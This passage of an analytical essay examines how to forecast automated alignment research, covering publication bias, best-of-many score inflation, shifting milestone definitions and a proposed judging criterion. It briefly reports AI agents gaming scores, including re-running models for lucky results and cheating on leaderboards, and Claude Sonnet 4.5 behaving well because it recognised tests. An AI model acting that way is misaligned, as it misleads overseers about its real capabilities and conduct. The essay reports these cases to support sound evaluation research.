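A defender of the forecast can reply that agents good at gradable work will help make the rest gradable. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated empirical researchers at scale to test and improve people's methods for evaluating research and the systems that produce it. These methods include detecting whether a model is scheming and using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

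Anthropic gives a more specific version. Weak-to-strong training can be graded, and if agents found a method for it that worked across many domains, researchers could use that method to train agents on tasks without a clear score, such as planning a research project. People would be the weak teacher, and the agent would learn to do better than their imperfect judgements. This is a reason to take the April result more seriously than a typical benchmark score, but the method lost its advantage on a production model, so it is not yet the general method the plan needs.

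But a new measure also needs checking. Cotton-Barratt classes designing a measure as conceptual work, so the reply works only if agents can do some of the work whose automation is in doubt. Cotton-Barratt also points out that if developers are better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, optimising the best available measure could give worse results than following their best guess about how to train. In the Arcadia case studies, agents often optimised measures that did not properly capture the alignment question behind them.

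This reply can be tested, however. Researchers could collect alignment research that experts have judged at length and ask agents to design a measure of quality without seeing the judgements. They would then count how often, in new pairs of papers, the one the experts prefer also scores higher on the measure. With 100 pairs, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way, so 80% agreement would be clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

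In the next and harder part of the test, other agents would try to write papers that score highly on the new measure, and experts who don't know the scores would judge the papers. The measure can guide research if the experts' ratings rise with the scores. If only the scores rise, the agents have learned to exploit the measure, as they did with the mathematics and coding tasks in April. A measure designed by people should go through the same procedure for comparison, because a forecaster needs to know whether agents can take over this work from people, which doesn't require the agents' measures to be perfect.

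Repeating the NeurIPS experiment on successive models would be a more direct check. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If progress on gradable tasks spreads to other tasks, experts' ratings of the agents' papers should rise too, perhaps after a delay. A forecaster would have to add that delay to any date based on gradable tasks alone.

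## How do unpublished failures and selected results distort the trend?

Even if researchers tested agents on a representative set of tasks, the trend would be misleading if they published only their successes. This is called publication bias. Researchers can cause a similar distortion within a single paper by trying many versions of a method and reporting the best score. Both practices make AI systems look better at research than they are. But researchers also often test old models or give agents poor tools, which makes AI systems look worse than they are, so we can't assume that the record is too optimistic.

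### The file drawer

*The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case of publication bias, in which none of the effects that researchers look for exist. About 5% of studies will still find a statistically significant effect by chance. If journals publish only those studies, every published finding is false, and the other 95% of studies stay in file drawers.

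Readers can't count the studies in the drawers, but they can calculate how many it would take to overturn a published finding. Each study has a z-score, which is its estimated effect divided by the standard error. If *k* published studies have z-scores that add up to *Z*, the number of unpublished studies needed to make the combined result insignificant is

X = Z² ÷ 2.706 − k

Ten studies with an average z-score of 2 have a *Z* of 20, so *X* is about 138. The formula assumes that the unpublished studies average zero, but if journals have already published the highest scores, the rest average slightly less than zero. In the extreme case, with a test for positive effects only, ten published studies would have an average z-score of about 2.06, and the unpublished studies would average −0.11. The formula then gives an *X* of 147, but 62 unpublished studies would be enough.

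Later statisticians tried to estimate how much a study's result affects its chance of publication. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) lets this chance depend on the range a study's p-value falls in, and estimates the chances together with the average effect. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to estimate the selection from replications. Suppose someone repeats every published study in the same way. If publication didn't depend on the result, a significant original with an insignificant repeat would be as common as the reverse. If the first case is 30 times as common, significant results were 30 times as likely to be published.

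Using replication data from experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. But selection doesn't always favour significant results. In a meta-analysis of whether deworming increases children's weight, insignificant results seemed more likely to be included, although the data were too noisy to exclude the possibility that there was no selection.

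### Evidence from machine learning

The most detailed measurement of reporting bias in machine learning comes from *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). It reviewed 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard numerical methods for solving equations from fluid mechanics. Machine learning was faster in 76 of the papers and slower in four.

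Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 60 used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning method with a standard solver set to unnecessarily high accuracy, and others chose an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method performed better in seven. One machine-learning method that had seemed 24 times faster than the standard method was ten times slower than the stronger baseline.

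McGreivy and Hakim also checked for results that papers leave out. Researchers already know that physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are slower than standard solvers on these problems. In a random sample of 60 papers that used the technique, only 12% reported its relative speed anywhere. Among the 76 papers that claimed an advantage in speed or computation, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof, and it comes from one specialised area.

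For comparison, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Scheel and colleagues' study of psychology papers. Positive results appeared in 96% of ordinary papers but in 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Researchers may choose this format for their riskier hypotheses, so selective publication may not explain the whole difference.

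Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in automated interpretability. The closest work examines published papers for other problems. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited one set of 10 interpretability papers and another of 30, and found none with a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the first set deliberately and don't treat their counts as estimates for the whole field. *Mechanist* had agents re-run 16 interpretability papers to compare the agents, not to find out how many of the papers' claims hold.

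In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picked examples among the field's pitfalls. They report that negative results and replications are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, which would make the missing results hard to count.

Some negative results are published, such as Huang and colleagues' tests of neuron labels, Heap and colleagues' tests on random networks and Google DeepMind's results on SAEs. But these are all failures of methods that other researchers already cared about. A team that builds a new agent that never works has much less reason to write it up. We can therefore infer little from the published failures about how many go unpublished.

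### Errors in level and in slope

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the inflation changes over time. In the earlier invented example, the time horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years and has to reach 512 hours. If published figures are always twice the true ones, the slope is right but the forecast is one doubling, or six months, too early.

If inflation changes, the slope is wrong too. When the ratio of published to true performance goes from *b₀* to *b₁* over *L* years, the error in the slope is

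log₂(b₁ ÷ b₀) ÷ L doublings a year

Suppose the factor by which selection inflates published results rises from 1 to 4 over two years. That adds one doubling a year to the published trend, so if the true rate is two doublings a year, the published rate is three.

| Published figures | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 | Doubling time | Forecast for 512 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 6 months | July 2028 |
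| Always twice the truth | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 6 months | January 2028 |
| Inflation rises from 1 to 4 | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 4 months | January 2027 |
| Inflation falls from 4 to 1 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 12 months | January 2031 |

With rising inflation, the forecast is 18 months too early. Twelve of those months come from the inflated final measurement and six from the slope. If the threshold were 8,192 hours, the final measurement would still account for 12 months, but the slope would account for 14. A slope error therefore matters more for distant thresholds.

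The last row has the worst forecast even though its final measurement is correct. This can happen when a field becomes more careful. Several of the checks on neuron labels and explanation scores came after the first optimistic results, so published scores in automated interpretability may have become less inflated since 2023. A trend through those scores would then be too flat.

The record could also be more inflated towards its end. *COMMON MISTEAKS*, a web page on statistical errors, quotes a review of clinical trials which found that positive results appear "more often, and more quickly" than negative ones. If this is also true of AI research, the latest year will contain too many successes until the slower failures are published, and a trend line fitted today will be too steep.

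### The best of many attempts

Picking the best result within a paper can inflate the reported score even if nobody hides a failed study. Suppose that 150 methods are equally good and that each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. The chance that every noise term is below *m* standard deviations is Φ(m)¹⁵⁰, where Φ(m) is the chance for a single term. This equals one half when *m* is about 2.6, so the best score's median error is about 2.6 standard deviations. The mean error is slightly higher, at about 2.65. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the best score is therefore about 8 points too high on average.

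This example exaggerates the problem for most real searches, because methods usually differ in quality and the winner may really be better. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation *τ*, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the average inflation for 150 methods is

2.65 × σ² ÷ √(σ² + τ²)

With 3 points of noise and a spread of 9 points in true quality, the inflation is only 2.5 points.

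In their August 2026 study of automated alignment research, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score in the comparison with human ideas is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150. They also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and one of those re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard.

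The study's held-out benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, because luck in the search doesn't carry over to a separate test. The experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was less protected, because it used the same audit to guide the search and to measure the final result.

Companies can select among whole models in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4. Closely related variants tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so 27 of them give fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that the 27 variants need the same correction for selection as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the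 variants are.

Yang and Chen also adapt Rosenthal's idea by asking how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. On another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant even without any hidden selection. One of the remaining gaps stopped being significant if the developer had tried as few as three variants.

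Reporting only the best of many attempts can create a false trend if the number of attempts grows. With five equally good methods, the best score exceeds the method's true value by 1.16 standard deviations of the noise on average. If researchers report the best of five in one year and the best of 150 two years later, a score with a noise standard deviation of 3 points rises by about 4.5 points on average without any improvement in the methods. Such growth in attempts is plausible with AI agents, because they make extra attempts cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour.

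### Biases that make AI look worse

Academic papers often test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

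The size of this gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for the rest. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a score for the model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large.

They also found that the gap was widening by 4.07 points a year, which would flatten the slope. If the best models improve by 15 points a year, the models in the median paper would improve by only about 11. If each point represents the same fraction of a doubling, a capability that doubles every six months would appear to double about every eight.

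Interpretability researchers face the same delays, although their field wasn't one of the five. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues published results obtained with Claude Opus 4.1, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already available. Their finding that an agent did no better than a single pass may not hold for the newer model.

A forecaster can correct for some of this by using the model's release date for each result instead of the paper's publication date. If every paper appears six months after its model, using publication dates makes the forecast six months late but doesn't change the slope. Release dates don't help when researchers choose a smaller, cheaper model from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.

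Models can also do badly because researchers give them too little computing power, poor tools or a bad prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which such choices affected performance on some tasks much more than the difference between model versions did. In their illustration, nine independent choices that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together preserve only about 39% (0.9⁹). Real choices aren't independent, since a better prompt can partly make up for a missing tool.

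Finally, companies may keep successful methods private to protect a commercial advantage. They may also keep embarrassing failures private, and outsiders can't count either.

### Which direction dominates?

| Source of bias | Effect on the level | When it changes the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished failures | Too high | Steeper if a growing share goes unpublished, or if failures appear later than successes |
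| Best of many attempts | Too high | Steeper if the number of attempts grows |
| Weak baselines and tests | Too high | Flatter if tests become stricter |
| Older or smaller models | Too low | Flatter if the gap from the best models widens |
| Too little computing power or poor tools | Too low | Steeper if researchers get better at using the models |
| Private successes | Too low | Flatter if companies keep more of them private |

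We can often tell the direction of the bias in an individual result. A published success probably overstates what the same agent would usually achieve, especially if it was the best of many attempts. The best available agent, given more computing power, may do better than a published failure suggests.

We can't tell whether these biases, on balance, overstate or understate progress across the whole record. Their effect on the slope is even harder to judge than their effect on the level, because it depends on how each bias has changed since 2023, which nobody has measured for automated interpretability. A large correction in either direction would be a guess, so keeping the central estimate and widening the interval is more reasonable.

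For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the net bias could have doubled or halved over three years. The slope is then uncertain by a third of a doubling per year in each direction. If the published trend shows two doublings per year, the true doubling time could be from about 5.1 to 7.2 months. Five more doublings would then take between 26 and 36 months, not counting any error in the level.

### Remedies and their costs

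Medical researchers and psychologists often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones should lie close to it, forming a funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. The plot is easy to make, but it needs many studies that estimate the same effect and report standard errors. Neuron correlations, circuit labels and audit success rates can't go on one plot. Selection models such as Hedges's have a similar limitation.

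Registered reports address the cause of the bias. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends them for machine learning and adds that feedback before an experiment is especially useful when computing is expensive. But they require reviewers to do careful work in advance. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), which proposes reviewing papers without their results, concedes that there aren't enough good reviewers to do this for every paper. Waiting for approval could also leave researchers testing an even older model.

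Researchers can avoid the wait by publishing a plan without having it reviewed. Gringras and Salahshoor did this and listed their later departures from the plan, such as switching to a cheaper language model to read the papers. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write up each method before seeing its score, and the system then locked the text. This adds little work when an agent does the writing. Locking the text prevents the agent from inventing a rationale after it sees the score, but not from promoting only its luckiest method.

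Researchers can address this by reporting every run. Chen and colleagues plotted the scores of all the methods their agents tried, including disqualified ones, so readers can see how many methods the best one was chosen from. Within a project, this mostly requires keeping good logs. Abandoned projects are harder to report, because someone has to spend time writing up work that may get few citations. *Reproducibility* (2025) suggests funding workshops for negative results, and *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing such results, points to an existing workshop at NeurIPS called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!". Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for negative results and replications in interpretability, which would be useful only if enough researchers contributed.

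Researchers can remove best-of-many inflation by rerunning the winning method on test questions they held back from the earlier attempts, and reporting only the new score. After 150 attempts of equal cost, the rerun adds less than 1% to the total cost.

For forecasting, the most useful remedy would be to test every major new model on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and similar tools, and to publish all the results. Even if the test overstated every model's ability by the same factor, the slope of the trend would still be right. The test would be expensive to maintain, because someone would have to pay for the computing, keep the answers out of training data and add harder tasks as models improved. Each time the tasks changed, the testers would also have to rerun some older models to check that the new scores were comparable with the old ones.

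## What counts as substantial alignment research, and has the standard moved?

A forecaster would still need a threshold for counting alignment research as automated, even if testers ran every major model on the same tasks and published all the results. Companies and forecasters have proposed several thresholds since 2023, which differ in what the AI system has to do, how much people may help it and who decides whether it has succeeded.

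### The definitions

In July 2023, two months after its neuron-labelling work, OpenAI set up a team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Automated interpretability had a supporting role, as a way to search the automated researcher's internals for problems.

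The plan's four-year deadline falls in July 2027. It is for solving the whole problem, so the automated researcher would have to exist well before then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, describes the same order of work. In a footnote, OpenAI says that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved.

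The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, and Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic. He still has a similar goal, a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that the team trusts more than itself to do the research well. He calls this "much easier" than aligning systems smarter than people. But this goal is a stricter standard than human-level ability, because a capable model could still be untrustworthy.

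OpenAI's later goals are about AI research in general. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying in October 2025 that an "intern-level" research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same two dates, but it described the 2028 goal as systems that can do more advanced AI research.

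By March 2026, "intern" had a more definite meaning. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it as a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built one. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment.

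Anthropic measures a share of work instead of setting a single milestone. According to Business Today, its R&D Automation Index rates each kind of AI research and development from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters that published the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder". It defines a company as having reached this milestone if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

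| Date and source | Wording | Test | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, OpenAI | "Roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as a means of solving superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | None for the researcher; evidence and arguments for the wider solution | For the wider solution, the machine learning and safety community |
| September 2026, OpenAI | "Research intern": well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long | Internal measurements, with no stated pass mark | OpenAI |
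| September 2026, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision, by March 2028 | None stated | Nobody named |
| September 2026, Anthropic, as described by Business Today | AI "leads": completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight | Share of measured research and development at AL4 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| 2026, AI Futures Project | Automated coder: a company would sooner lose all its software engineers than its AI | A hypothetical choice, which the forecasters estimate from time horizons | The forecasters |

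Only the 2023 aim is specifically about alignment research, and it has no test. None of the definitions combines a numerical pass mark with a judge outside the company. OpenAI's intern would therefore fit the definition whether it succeeded at most of its multi-day tasks or only a few.

### One set of facts, several dates

Whether AI had automated research at Anthropic by autumn 2026 depends on how automation is defined. Business Today reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work in August and led 26% of it, up from under 1% in February. AI had not reached full autonomy in any area. A forecaster who counts collaboration would say automation had already arrived, while one who requires AI to lead half the work would expect it fairly soon. A forecaster who requires full autonomy would have no successes to extrapolate from.

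The Indian Express reports that in METR's polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over roughly the same period, the company's capability scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures can be right, since faster individual work may leave other bottlenecks in place, but the productivity estimate also relies on staff guessing how they would have worked without AI.

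These figures cover all research and development. Business Today reports that safety received about 6% of the computing power for this work in one week of July, so the index could rise a lot without any change in alignment research. But safety's share of the computing power for AI-driven research was about 12%, so by that measure Anthropic was using AI agents more heavily in safety work than elsewhere.

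A forecaster can also change a predicted date without redefining the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project bases his forecast for the automated coder on the time horizon he thinks such a system would need at an 80% success rate. In early 2026 he cut his median estimate of that horizon from three years to one, which means log₂(3), or about 1.6, fewer doublings are needed to reach it. At his doubling time of four months, this moves the date about six months earlier, compared with almost nine months at his previous doubling time of 5.5 months.

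He lowered the requirement because of the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's measured time horizon had already contributed to his shorter doubling time, so he may have counted some of the evidence twice. Lowering the requirement was a separate and reasonable correction if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he had expected from a model with that horizon, but not if it impressed him only because its horizon was long. His published explanation is too brief to tell which was the case.

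### What researchers want from interpretability

While these definitions were changing, so were the goals of interpretability researchers. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. At the time, Anthropic's interpretability team was mainly trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together.

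Google DeepMind's team gave up a similar ambition that year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for the real goal. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which they judged by sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say how a given improvement affected what the tool could do.

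Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They got a more informative test result without explaining most of the network.

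Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic science. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so reading their output catches fewer problems. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyber attacks on real people and organisations, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

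If interpretability researchers now do different work, a trend in automating the old work may be of little use for predicting when AI will automate the new work. Of the ten rows in the earlier table, only the two on auditing for hidden goals closely resemble the investigations that Lindsey describes, and their results aren't comparable with each other, so forecasters have no trend for the new work.

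The old results would still be useful if the same skills mattered in both kinds of work. Explaining a circuit and investigating why a model misbehaved both require an agent to write code, choose interventions and drop hypotheses that fail. Researchers could check this by giving a dozen models both the circuit tasks and the hidden-goal audits. If the same models did best on both, the old trend would at least show the direction of progress on the new work. The rankings may not match, however, since Khan and colleagues found that the model that described artificial circuits best did worst on a natural one.

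The change of aim could also speed up automation without any improvement in AI. Proxy tasks suit agents because their results are objective. If researchers turn more of interpretability into such tasks, agents will be able to do a larger share of the work called interpretability. People would still have to choose the proxies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether success on a proxy would convince them that they had made progress on the underlying goal, and an agent that sees only its score can work on the task without considering that question.

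The older ambition may also revive. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 neuron study now at the company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in large modern models are understandable after all. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this solid work but warns that the figure can't be compared directly with an earlier one of 1.7%. Even if Cammarata is right, much of the increase would come from better tools and networks that are easier to interpret, so it wouldn't show a fifty-fold improvement in AI's ability to do research.

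### Lowered, raised or corrected?

People might change a standard to declare success by lowering it, to raise it after an AI system has met the old one, or to correct it after finding that it measured the wrong thing. The record contains some evidence for each explanation.

One reason to think the standard has fallen is a change in who judges the work. In 2023 OpenAI committed to convincing the wider research community, but in 2026 it announced an AI intern based on its own measurements. The required ability also fell, from a human-level researcher to an assistant that people direct. In interpretability, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a field that gave up on a single technique for understanding networks after methods that worked on simple models failed on real ones. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post saw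 the pragmatic turn as part of a wider pattern in AI safety, where "everyone sure seems to have given up" on solving alignment.

But the intern is a step towards OpenAI's 2028 goal and doesn't replace the 2023 one, which covered a much harder problem. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. If so, researchers who drop an ambitious aim may be choosing a better route to safety, although they would be wrong to report a modest result as if they had achieved the original aim.

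The argument that the standard has risen is that much of what counted as an ambition in 2023 now counts as routine. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton divide the automation of alignment research into four levels. Transformer places using language models to interpret other models, and even Anthropic's auditing agents, at the lowest level, where human-written procedures partly automate some tasks. Someone told in 2023 that AI agents would far outperform two researchers at weak-to-strong supervision might well have called that automated alignment research. In 2026 a sceptic could say it didn't count because the task had a fixed score.

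The sceptic has a good defence in this case. In March 2025, a year before the agents succeeded, Pfau had already declined to apply his forecast to work that can't be checked automatically, so the objection is not an excuse invented after the result.

A correction to a measure is easiest to defend when someone can point to a case the old measure got wrong. Huang and colleagues found such cases among high-scoring neuron labels. Sonnet 4.5's 0% misalignment rate is another example, because the model still misbehaved when it was less aware of being tested. A real correction should also apply to old results, including those its proponents liked.

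We can tell these readings apart by scoring the newest system under both the old standard and the new one, and by checking when and why people changed the standard.

| Reading | Newest system, old standard | Newest system, new standard | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered to declare success | Fails | Passes | The new wording appears close to the announcement of success |
| Raised after a success | Passes | Fails | Nobody made the objection before the success |
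| Corrected | Passes or fails | Passes or fails | A clear case that the old measure got wrong; earlier results also get new scores |

More than one row can apply. A company might replace a bad measure and also choose a replacement that its product happens to pass.

It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the standard for its intern. The clause about tasks of a few days was public six months before the announcement, which counts against a last-minute change. However, Heaven described an "autonomous" intern, while the intern in OpenAI's September definition works under human direction. This might be a looser standard or only a different emphasis, since human interns also have supervisors. We can't score the system by either version because neither includes a success rate.

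Kokotajlo kept the milestone the same and revised his estimate of what it requires. That doesn't count as lowering or raising the standard, since no system passes his old requirement or his new one and he didn't declare success. The AI Futures Project had promised to update in both directions, and readers can test that promise by checking whether Kokotajlo ever raises the requirement in response to a disappointing model. The project's August 2026 update, "Uplift and Revenue", added methods for forecasting coding automation. Having more methods can make a forecast less dependent on one measure, but it also gives a forecaster more freedom to choose which to believe.

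Google DeepMind's team corrected a measure and changed its goal at the same time. Its doubts about reconstruction scores are a good reason to use different tests, but dropping complete reverse engineering is a separate decision. Nanda and colleagues openly write that the old goal still feels far out of reach, and that their new work is broader than what people usually call mechanistic interpretability. A forecaster would still be lowering the standard if they predicted that reverse engineering would be automated and later claimed to be right because agents could do the pragmatic tasks.

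### A criterion written in advance

Such disputes are easier to settle when the original wording is still available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an archive of goals the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, dated 19 February 2026, was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the stated test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October. It judged the result itself, but readers can compare its account with the goal it set in February.

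A criterion for automated alignment research could use the same approach with outside judges. The following is an invented example.

1. Tasks: each January, from 2028, alignment researchers at ten organisations submit unpublished projects that they are about to start, each likely to take one person three months. The testers draw at random 20 projects that have a fixed score and 20 that don't.
2. Human help: a person gives the AI system the question, two pages of background and the same budget for experiments as the human researcher. After that, people may repair equipment and block dangerous actions, but they may not suggest ideas, correct errors or choose between results. The testers publish a log of every intervention.
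3. Judges: the researchers carry out their projects as planned. For each project, three experts with no ties to the system's developer receive both reports in the same format, with the code and data. They aren't told which report is which, and each chooses the one they would rather rely on.
4. Success rate: the AI system wins a project if at least two judges choose its report. It passes if it wins at least 10 of the 20 projects with a fixed score and at least 10 of the 20 without one.
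5. Date of decision: the testers announce the result by 30 September each year. Alignment research counts as automated from the first announcement that a system has passed. If none has passed by 30 September 2035, anyone who predicted automation by then was wrong.

Changing a clause creates a new criterion, and the testers continue to report results under the old one. The human side of the test takes ten person-years of work, but most of that is not extra work because the researchers had already planned the projects.

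The separate pass marks prevent a system from passing on gradable tasks alone. A system that won 80% of the projects with a score and 10% of the others would almost never pass. But pass marks also make the result depend partly on luck. A system exactly as good as the researchers, with a 50% chance of winning each project, has about a 59% chance of winning at least 10 out of 20 and about a 35% chance of doing so in both groups. A system that wins 70% of the time passes in about 97% of tests. The criterion would therefore often date automation a year or more after AI systems had matched the researchers.

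### The hardest clauses to agree on

People could probably agree on the date of decision, and could settle a dispute over the success rate by reporting results at both 50% and 80%. Agreeing on the tasks is harder. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be four times as long. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every four months, choosing one set of tasks over the other moves the date by about 17 months.

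Under the invented criterion, the system also works on a question that a researcher has already chosen. Those who agree with Africa that finding the question is the main bottleneck would say that meeting the criterion shows only that AI can do the easier part. The testers could add projects in which the system chooses its own question, but judges would then have to compare reports on different subjects and would probably agree less often.

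Disagreement over human help could matter as much. People intervened in over half of the agents' successes on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting those successes more than doubles the success rate. A ban on all help would be simple to enforce but unrealistic, because human researchers ask colleagues for advice too. If the rules allow some help, someone has to decide whether a question like "have you checked the random seed?" is routine or a correction.

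Who judges whether the standard has been met may be the most contentious question. In November 2026 METR published two reports on Anthropic, based on extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and wrote that, on her reading, the models had crossed a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy.

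Outsiders can't easily check who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

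More access might not have produced agreement, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The invented criterion partly avoids this problem by using projects whose code and data the judges can see. Companies might still refuse to submit their most important projects, in which case the test would cover only the alignment research they are willing to show outsiders.

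## Which past cases should the record be compared with?

Even if forecasters agree on a criterion for automated alignment research, they still have to estimate how likely AI systems are to meet it by a given date. One way is to look at how similar efforts turned out, but people disagree about which efforts are similar, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

### Inside and outside views

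In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes his account. After about a year, each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had all taken seven to ten years. He saw no reason why this team would do better, and thought it was slightly below average. The team finished about eight years later, and according to *The outside view* nobody ever used the textbook.

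The estimates of 18 to 30 months came from what *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the inside view, which means predicting from the plans and details of the case at hand. The outside view means predicting from the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had drawn much the same contrast in the 1970s. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Knowing the statistics evidently isn't enough to prevent this, since the expert who knew them had written down an estimate about as short as everyone else's.

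A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to predict it. Kahneman's team had one obvious reference class, but a forecaster of alignment automation has several. This creates the reference-class problem, because the same event can have a different probability in each class.

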